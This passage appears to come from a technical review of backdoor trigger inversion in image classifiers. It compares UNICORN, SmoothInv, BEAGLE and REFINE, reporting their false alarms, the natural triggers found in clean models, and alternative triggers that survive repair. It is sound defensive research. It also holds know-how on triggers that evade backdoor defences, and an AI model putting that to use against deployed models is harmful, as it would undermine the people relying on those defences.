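The mask-size experiments also suggest that the mask doesn't describe the planted trigger very directly. Wang and colleagues varied the limit on EfficientNetB0 and measured how similar the internal features were to those of the planted trigger, as they had for the reconstruction limit:

| Trigger | Limit 1% | Limit 3% | Limit 5% | Limit 10% | Limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 3 by 3 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
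| Patch, 9 by 9 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 1977 filter | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Small warp (WaNet) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Reduced colour depth (BppAttack) | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

For the small patch, the features match poorly when the mask is limited to 1% and best when the limit is 10%. The patch covers only 0.9% of the pixels, so a 1% mask would have room for it and the features should match well if P and Q left the image unchanged. The 9 by 9 patch is nine times as large but also does well with a limit of about 10%. The search apparently doesn't find the simple coordinates in which a patch remains a patch, so it needs much more of the space than the small patch occupies.

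Raising the disentanglement limit from 0.5 to 5 reduces the similarity to between 0.49 and 0.64. A limit of 5 requires a probability of less than 1%, so it hardly restricts anything. For SSIM, limits of 0.85 and 0.90 work about equally well, and better than 0.65 or 0.95. Using 50 clean samples per class instead of ten changes almost nothing, but using only two reduces the similarity to between 0.56 and 0.74.

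At the default settings, the similarity ranges from 0.69 for BppAttack to 0.88 for the small patch. Wang and colleagues don't give a reference value, such as the similarity between triggered images and genuine images of the target class, so it is hard to say how good 0.69 is.

### Tests by other groups

Two groups tested UNICORN on their own models, each comparing it with a method it had developed. They therefore had less reason to tune UNICORN carefully, but their results point to the same weakness.

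When Xu and colleagues tested BTI-DBF, they also ran UNICORN, with its default settings. It identified the right target label in these shares of the trials:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Blended noise | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Small warp (WaNet) | 86% | 34% | 28% |
| Input-aware | 18% | 32% | 32% |
| Reduced colour depth (BppAttack) | 34% | 18% | 42% |

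The input-aware result is expected, because those triggers need a new pattern for each image, while UNICORN looks for one mask and one pattern. UNICORN was built for attacks that include WaNet and BppAttack. On CIFAR-10, it found WaNet's target in 86% of trials, compared with 16% for Neural Cleanse, but on traffic signs it found the target in only 34%, compared with 36% for Neural Cleanse. BTI-DBF found the target in at least 94% of trials for every trigger in the table on all three datasets.

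Xu and colleagues gave each method 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, 25 times as many as in the original tests, so a lack of images doesn't explain the poor results. The choice of measure may explain more. On BppAttack, UNICORN had an ASR-Inv of 99.33% in its own paper but identified the target in only 34% of Xu and colleagues' trials. Both figures can be correct if the search also succeeds for labels that have no backdoor.

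The feature distances in the same tests are also less favourable to UNICORN than the original similarities. On CIFAR-10 models backdoored with WaNet, UNICORN's images were further from the truly triggered ones than Neural Cleanse's were (0.50 against 0.41), even though UNICORN identified the right label much more often. BTI-DBF's distance was 0.15.

In *BAN*, Xu and colleagues included clean models, so their experiments show the false alarms directly. Because UNICORN had flagged every model with its default settings, they tightened the limits, reducing the mask from 10% to 1% and allowing less visible change. These are the numbers of CIFAR-10 models that UNICORN flagged, out of 20:

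| Models | ResNet18 | VGG16 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| Blended noise | 19 | 18 | 18 |
| Small warp (WaNet) | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| Input-aware | 11 | 17 | 16 |
| Reduced colour depth (BppAttack) | 17 | 15 | 8 |
| Clean | 6 | 6 | 8 |

On ResNet18, the counts for patches and WaNet are close to the original 19 and 18. UNICORN therefore still detects backdoors in another group's models, but its false alarm rate is no longer low, since it flagged 20 of the 60 clean models. On DenseNet121, it flagged 8 of 20 BppAttack models and 8 of 20 clean ones, so its flags did not help distinguish the two. In the same experiments, Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 60 clean models and caught more of the patch backdoors, 56 of 60 compared with UNICORN's 49.

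*BAN* reports an average accuracy of 78.61% for UNICORN, compared with 72.5% for FeatureRE and 60.56% for Neural Cleanse. However, clean models make up only a sixth of that average. Weighting clean and backdoored models equally, to match the equal numbers in the original tests, lowers UNICORN's accuracy to about 74%.

Backdoors are presumably rare in practice, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose a defender scans 1,000 models and 50 of them have a backdoor. At the average rates in *BAN*, UNICORN would flag about 41 of the 50 and about 317 of the 950 clean models, so only about one flag in nine would be correct.

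The tighter limits may also have made the recovered triggers worse. In the original experiments, a mask limit of 1% gave the lowest similarity to the planted trigger for every attack. If the 10% limit lets UNICORN find triggers in clean models, and the 1% limit prevents a good reconstruction, there may be no value that avoids both problems. The two sets of experiments used different architectures, though, so a value in between might work. Xu and colleagues noticed that the defaults were too loose because they had clean models to compare. A defender with one suspicious model and no clean ones would see only that UNICORN had found a trigger.

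The 2026 *TrojAI Final Report* calls UNICORN a robust solution but adds no independent evidence. The 95.60% it cites is Wang and colleagues' own average, and TrojAI funded their work.

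## When an inverted trigger counts as the planted one

A recovered trigger can work almost every time without being the one the attacker planted. In tests on BppAttack, UNICORN's trigger had an attack success rate (ASR-Inv) of 99.33% on one network. On another, the internal features it produced had a similarity of only 0.69 to those produced by the planted trigger. Whether such a trigger is good enough depends on what the defender wants to do with it.

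### Success, visual match and feature match

Let F be the planted trigger function and F′ the recovered one, and cut the model into h and g as before, so that M(x) = g(h(x)). There are three ways to compare the two triggers:

- F′ is successful if M(F′(x)) is the target label for nearly every clean image x. ASR-Inv measures this.
- F′ matches F visually if F′(x) looks like F(x), either to a person or by a measure such as SSIM.
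- F′ matches F in its features if h(F′(x)) is close to h(F(x)).

In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter want a recovered trigger to be both "successful" and "faithful", where "faithful" means close to the true trigger, for example in how it looks. They don't treat internal features separately, although two triggers that look different can have the same effect inside the model.

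If F′(x) and F(x) are identical pictures, they have the same features and therefore get the same label. The reverse doesn't hold, because many pictures can share the same features, and many different features can lead to the same label. If the pictures match only approximately, their features and labels can differ. For example, a model trained to respond to one precise patch may not respond to a patch that is a single pixel off.

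A defender can normally check only success, because the other two comparisons require the planted trigger. Researchers who planted the trigger can make all three.

The layer with three neurons shows how success can come apart from the rest. In that example, the "frog" score was four times the first activation, and the "truck" score was the second activation plus twice the third. Suppose three different changes to the frog picture have these effects:

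| Change to the picture | Activations | "Frog" score | "Truck" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted yellow square | (0.8, 0.1, 5) | 3.2 | 10.1 |
| Blue stripe along the bottom | (0.8, 0.1, 5) | 3.2 | 10.1 |
| Texture that resembles wheels | (0.8, 10.1, 0) | 3.2 | 10.1 |

All three triggers succeed. The stripe matches the square's features but not its appearance, and the texture matches neither. If the scores for the other classes are also equal, all three have the same cross-entropy, so that loss doesn't favour the square. A penalty on size could even favour the stripe.

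Suppose the search can use only single-colour squares in the top right corner. It can't produce the stripe or the texture, so any successful result will be close to the planted trigger. If the search can put any pattern anywhere, it can also produce the stripe, and if it can edit the whole picture with a neural network, it can also produce the texture. Each expansion adds candidates without removing any, so the planted trigger has more competitors. But the defender can't simply keep the search narrow, because a search limited to corner squares can't find a trigger that is a filter or a warp.

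### Recovered triggers that work better than the planted one

Sun and Kolter's experiments include triggers that beat the original. Their method, SmoothInv, starts from a single clean image. It adds random noise to 40 copies, averages the model's predictions for them, and uses gradients to find a change that raises the averaged score for the target label. Averaging over noisy copies suppresses many faint adversarial patterns, while a planted trigger often survives the noise. For comparison, they ran the same search on the original model without the noise. They then added each recovered change to other images:

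| Planted trigger | ASR of the planted trigger | Search without noise | SmoothInv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon patch | 100.00% | 36.00% | 88.00% |
| 30 by 30 coloured square | 54.00% | 54.00% | 88.20% |
| Pattern of nine pixels | 99.29% | 84.08% | 99.50% |
| Single pixel | 79.73% | 84.89% | 99.53% |

For the single pixel, even the plain adversarial search found a change that worked more often than the attacker's trigger. This is less surprising given that the search could move an image by a distance of 5 or 10, while the single pixel moves it by 1.04 on average. ASR-Inv therefore can't measure how closely an inverted trigger resembles the planted one, since a perfect copy of the coloured square would score only 54%.

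Sun and Kolter judged by eye whether the inverted triggers matched the planted ones. For the polygon, SmoothInv produced a patch of green pixels on the foreground object, where the attacker had placed the green original. For the nine-pixel pattern, it produced contrasting pixels in the correct corner. For the coloured square, it produced small separate specks in some of the right colours. These specks barely resembled the planted trigger, but they exceeded its ASR by the widest margin. All of these triggers were patches, so the experiments don't show whether noise would also help to recover a filter or a warp.

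### Many triggers for one backdoor

If several triggers can activate the same backdoor, training the model to ignore one of them may leave the others working. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that this is what usually happens. They define the backdoor region as

R = {z : g(z) = target label}

where z is a vector of internal features. An alternative trigger is any other transformation that moves most images into R.

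This definition is too broad to identify a backdoor. R contains every feature vector that the model labels "truck", including those from ordinary photographs of trucks. Any successful trigger therefore reaches R, and so does an adversarial example on a clean model.

To narrow this down, Abad and colleagues also compute a backdoor direction d. They subtract the average features of clean images from the average features of the same images with the planted trigger, then scale the result to length one. In the three-neuron example, d is (0, 0, 1), so the blue stripe moves the features along d and the wheel texture doesn't. Their search changes an image to maximise

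−ℓ(M(x), target label) + β h(x)·d

where ℓ is the cross-entropy and β sets the weight of the second term. In the main experiments, no colour value may change by more than 32 levels out of 255. The search needs the planted trigger to compute d, so it is a research tool and not an inversion method.

They found that moving the features of 100 clean images along the single direction d was enough to change the label predicted by a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance to the triggered features, and to nearly 100% after the full distance.

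The search then found working changes for most images, including on models that the researchers had repaired. One repair came from *BAN* and retrains the model while disturbing its neurons. The other, neural attention distillation (NAD), trains the model to imitate the internal attention maps of a clean one. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18:

| Backdoor | Planted trigger | Alternative triggers | Planted, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Planted, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
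|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.30% | 99.78% | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended picture | 83.98% | 99.53% | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Small warp (WaNet) | 60.29% | 100.0% | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Input-aware | 88.32% | 92.36% | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Both repairs reduced the success rate of most planted triggers to about chance, but the alternative triggers still worked on 63% to 87% of images. That gap is large, though the paper's introduction suggests a larger one, with claimed success rates above 90% after defences.

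Abad and colleagues also tested what happens when a defender has recovered the planted trigger exactly. They retrained the model for five passes over data in which 10% of the images carried that trigger but kept their correct labels. The planted trigger's ASR fell close to chance, except for input-aware backdoors, and clean accuracy barely changed. Alternative triggers made before the retraining often still worked, and a new search on the retrained model found more.

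It is less certain that these changes use the planted backdoor. The search makes a new change for every image, as an ordinary adversarial attack does, and clean models are vulnerable to such attacks too. The paper reports no guided search on clean models, only that the planted triggers have no effect on them.

On ResNet18, the guided search also succeeded no more often than a plain targeted attack with the same limit on colour changes, for any of the four backdoors on any of the three datasets. The guided changes aligned better with d, but d may partly point towards ordinary truck features, because the planted trigger also has to raise the "truck" score.

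Abad and colleagues write that the strongest evidence they could get would be a single alternative pattern that works across many images, but they leave this to future work. *Neural Cleanse* already reports something close to it. On one face-recognition model, retraining with a single recovered pattern that looked unlike the planted trigger largely removed the backdoor. The retraining would hardly have had this effect unless the two patterns relied on some of the same features.

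By contrast, after retraining on the per-image changes, those same changes still worked on more than 95% of images for three of the four CIFAR-10 backdoors with ResNet18. Such changes may share no pattern that the model could learn to ignore.

### Working triggers in models that nobody attacked

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues searched for triggers in 56 models trained without any poisoned data. Forty were image classifiers, 14 processed language and two analysed software. They call a trigger in such a model a natural backdoor if the model is accurate on clean inputs, one fixed transformation makes the model give most inputs the same wrong label, and a person still sees the original class.

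The researchers wrote one search for each family of attacks and limited how much each search could change the image. For local changes, small networks generate the mask and the pattern. For changes to the whole image, an encoder turns the image into features, a trainable layer alters them, and a decoder turns them back into an image. A trigger counted only if it was no larger than the corresponding planted one.

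They found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. The best of three existing scanners found 65, all of them patches. For 20 CIFAR-10 models, they tried five or six target labels per model and reported the highest ASR:

| Kind of trigger | Average ASR in clean models | Models with an ASR above 90%, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.31% | 11 |
| Blended picture | 86.39% | 13 |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 68.65% | 0 |
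| Photo filter | 67.99% | 1 |
| Sunset style (DFST) | 89.78% | 11 |
| Small warp (WaNet) | 31.50% | 0 |
| Input-aware | 57.73% | 0 |
| Hidden message | 95.53% | 19 |

With these searches, UNICORN's 90% threshold would flag 11 of the 20 clean models for a sunset style and 19 for a hidden message. The searches differ from UNICORN's, so the counts don't predict its false alarm rate, but they show that some kinds of trigger can reach 90% on many clean models. A warp that reached 90% would be much stronger evidence of tampering, because the search for warps never exceeded 47% on a clean model.

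A search can find triggers that nobody planted even when its transformation has an exact inverse. Tao and colleagues used the same trigger formula as UNICORN, but fixed φ as the Fourier transform, which has an exact inverse. In 20 normally trained models, their search found triggers with an average ASR of 89.40%. These triggers mainly changed high-frequency components and looked like raindrops or ripples.

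The same group built natural triggers on three models and tried them on others with different architectures. Most worked on more than 70% of images, and the researchers concluded that the training data were the main cause. A defender who has a clean model for the same task could therefore test an inverted trigger on it. A natural trigger will often work on the clean model too, whereas Abad and colleagues found that planted triggers worked there only at the level of chance. A defender without such a model needs some other comparison, such as the one in Ex-Ray.

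Flagging a clean model is a false alarm only if the goal is to detect tampering. Tao and colleagues argue that natural triggers are as dangerous as planted ones, since an attacker with access to the model and a few images can find and use them. A company deciding whether to sue its supplier should care whether a trigger was planted, but it might reject the model for use in a car either way.

### What each use requires

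To flag a model, the defender needs a successful trigger of a kind that clean models rarely have, even if it doesn't look like the planted one. In their own validation, Tao and colleagues accepted recovered triggers that looked quite different from the planted ones, because the recovered triggers reached an ASR of up to 100%. That is reasonable for detection, but a high ASR is only weak evidence that the search found the attacker's trigger.

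Repair depends more on whether the inverted trigger relies on the same features as the planted one. If it does, retraining on it can teach the model to ignore the planted trigger even when the two look different, as in the face-recognition example. A trigger of the wrong kind helps much less. When Tao and colleagues retrained a clean model on natural patches, the attack success rate of new patches fell from 94.99% to 26.93%, but the rate for filters fell only from 47.56% to 35.93%. Retraining on triggers for whole-image style changes reduced the rate for filters to 0%, while patches still worked on 82.12% of images.

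Cleaning incoming images requires a recovered trigger that looks like the planted one. The defender adds the recovered trigger to clean images and trains a second network to restore the originals. If the attacker blended a faint cartoon cat into the pictures but the search recovered a green tint, the network learns to remove green tints and does not remove the cat.

*REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) shows this problem with BTI-DBF, which separates benign features before it searches for a trigger. On a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor, BTI-DBF recovered the patch and the cleaning network removed it. On a model with a blended trigger, the recovered pattern looked very different from the planted one, and the cleaned picture still contained much of the trigger. The BTI-DBF paper reports that the method found the correct target label in every trial with a blended trigger, so finding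 the label is easier than recovering a trigger good enough for cleaning.

Chen and colleagues then measured the ASR that remained after cleaning. REFINE, in the last column, is their own defence and doesn't use inversion:

| Dataset and trigger | No defence | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 100% | 37.40% | 22.96% | 5.60% | 0.78% |
| CIFAR-10, blended picture | 100% | 89.47% | 53.46% | 61.52% | 1.73% |
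| CIFAR-10, small warp | 99.97% | 6.24% | 6.67% | 4.37% | 0.97% |
| ImageNet, patch | 99.55% | 61.93% | 88.90% | 6.17% | 1.81% |
| ImageNet, blended picture | 98.93% | 96.90% | 98.00% | 97.67% | 1.11% |
| ImageNet, small warp | 98.81% | 91.80% | 94.86% | 92.17% | 1.36% |

A low ASR after cleaning doesn't prove that the recovered trigger matches the planted one. Neural Cleanse can't represent a warp, yet its cleaning network cut WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 6.24%. The network probably altered the images enough to destroy the delicate warp by accident. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 91.15% to 83.81%, and the warp survived on the larger ImageNet images.

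### Defending without a recovered trigger

REFINE leaves the suspicious model unchanged but puts a network in front of it and a new list of labels behind it:

1. Assign each output of the model a new meaning. For example, "ship" could now mean "frog".
2. Record the label that the original model gives to each clean image. The defender doesn't need correct labels.
3. Train a U-Net to rewrite the images so that the model's answers, read with the new meanings, agree with the recorded labels. A frog has to become a picture that the model calls "ship".
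4. During training, also push rewritten images of the same class closer together and those of different classes further apart.

A cleaning network that keeps the old labels can leave a picture almost unchanged, so the trigger may survive. With the new labels, the U-Net has to change every picture a lot. When Chen and colleagues removed the relabelling to test this on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose from 0.68% to 70.76% for the patch and from 0.88% to 99.53% for WaNet.

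With the full method, ASR stayed below 3% for all seven attacks on both datasets. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by up to three points. On ImageNet, the paper's results show a drop in accuracy for four of the seven attacks, the largest from 71.64% to 67.11%, although its text says that accuracy improved. ASR was also low, at about 1%, when the attacker trained the backdoored model against a simulated version of REFINE.

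The ASR may overstate how well REFINE works. If a trigger survived the rewriting and the model still predicted "truck", the relabelling would change that prediction to some other class. The attack would count as a failure because the attacker didn't get the target label, but the image would still be mislabelled. Chen and colleagues' main results don't include how often triggered images were labelled correctly, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

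REFINE doesn't detect whether a model has a backdoor or identify the label the attacker chose. It is useful to someone who has to run a model they don't trust, but it gives them no grounds for rejecting the model.

### When the defender has a few triggered images

Inversion becomes easier if someone has caught the attacker using the trigger. Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *BEAGLE*, assume that the defender has ten triggered images, 100 clean ones and the model, and knows both the correct class of the triggered images and the target label. The defender also has a generative network trained to produce natural pictures. BEAGLE splits each triggered image into a clean picture and a trigger:

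1. Start with a rough guess at the trigger and remove it from the triggered image.
2. Use the generative network to turn what is left into a natural-looking picture.
3. Compare this picture with the triggered image to improve the guess at the trigger.
4. Put the trigger back on the reconstructed picture and penalise any difference from the captured image.
5. Check that the model gives the reconstructed picture its correct class, and gives the target label when the trigger is on that picture or on other clean images.
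6. Repeat until the results settle.

Step 4 is the main advantage over ordinary inversion. The blue stripe and the wheel texture both pass a test of attack success, but neither can reproduce a captured image with a yellow square. The defender can therefore use a captured image to check whether an inverted trigger looks like the planted one, without already knowing the planted one.

BEAGLE tries two forms of trigger and keeps the one that works better. The first is the mask and pattern from Neural Cleanse, which it can also run backwards:

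x = (F(x) − m ⊙ t) / (1 − m)

For the pale tint with m = 0.3 and t = 0.9, a triggered value of 0.62 gives (0.62 − 0.27) / 0.7 = 0.5, the original value. Where m is 1, the trigger completely replaces the original pixel, so the generative network has to fill in the missing value.

In the second form, each new colour value is a weighted sum of the old values in a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, plus a constant. The weights can differ from one position to the next. The earlier warp example, which takes each new colour from half a pixel to the right in the old picture, has weights of 0.5 for the pixel itself and 0.5 for its right neighbour. The earlier contrast filter has a weight of 1.5 for the pixel itself and a constant of −0.25. A 32 by 32 colour image needs 30,720 weights and constants, compared with 4,096 numbers for a mask and a pattern. A penalty keeps the weights at nearby positions similar.

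This form covers small warps and many filters, but not all triggers outside pixel space. It treats the colour channels separately, so it can't convert a picture to greyscale exactly. It also relies on weighted sums, which can't round colours to fixed levels. The ten attacks in the evaluation don't include BppAttack.

In a test with seven attacks, BEAGLE used the mask and pattern for patches, reflections and stripes. It used weighted sums for hidden messages, WaNet and the Gotham filter. The recovered triggers had attack success rates of 91% to 100%. Across the wider evaluation, BEAGLE's triggers averaged 96%, compared with 45% for Februus, an older method that cuts out the suspicious area and fills it in. The model correctly classified all of BEAGLE's reconstructed clean images, but only 38% of those from Februus.

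Cheng and colleagues also used the recovered triggers to repair CIFAR-10 models. Retraining with 1% of the original training data reduced the average ASR over ten attacks from 99.3% to 4.8%, compared with 28.4% after ordinary retraining and 12.5% after NAD. WaNet's ASR fell to 1.5% and the Gotham filter's to 5.0%, but the sunset style still worked on 14.2% of images. These figures cover only the planted triggers, so they don't rule out the alternatives that Abad and colleagues describe.

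BEAGLE can also use captured attacks to improve scans of other models, for which the defender has no triggered images. It summarises the recovered triggers and penalises a search that strays too far from them. For the polygon patches in TrojAI, for example, the mask size had to lie between about 1,033 and 1,600, whereas Neural Cleanse always favours a smaller mask. Cheng and colleagues added this guidance to ABS and tested it on 30 clean and 30 backdoored CIFAR-10 models per attack, after studying five other models with the same kind of backdoor:

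| Trigger | Accuracy, ABS alone | Accuracy with BEAGLE | Average ASR found in clean models, ABS alone | Average ASR found in clean models with BEAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal stripes | 50% | 90% | 55% | 40% |
| Blended picture | 85% | 93% | 29% | 54% |
| Hidden message | 52% | 95% | 18% | 74% |
| Small warp (WaNet) | 58% | 93% | 20% | 80% |
| Sunset style (DFST) | 58% | 92% | 30% | 79% |

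Detection improved a lot, but with the richer form, weighted sums, the search also found fairly successful triggers in clean models (last two columns). For WaNet, their average ASR was 80%, against 94% in backdoored models. With a threshold of 88%, the scanner still told most clean and backdoored models apart, but a threshold of 75% would probably have flagged many clean models.

A scanner built from past attacks helps only against kinds of attack that someone has already caught. In a test on 20 WaNet models and 20 clean ones, a scanner built from patch attacks flagged none of the backdoored models, one built from filter attacks flagged two, and one built from other WaNet attacks flagged 18.
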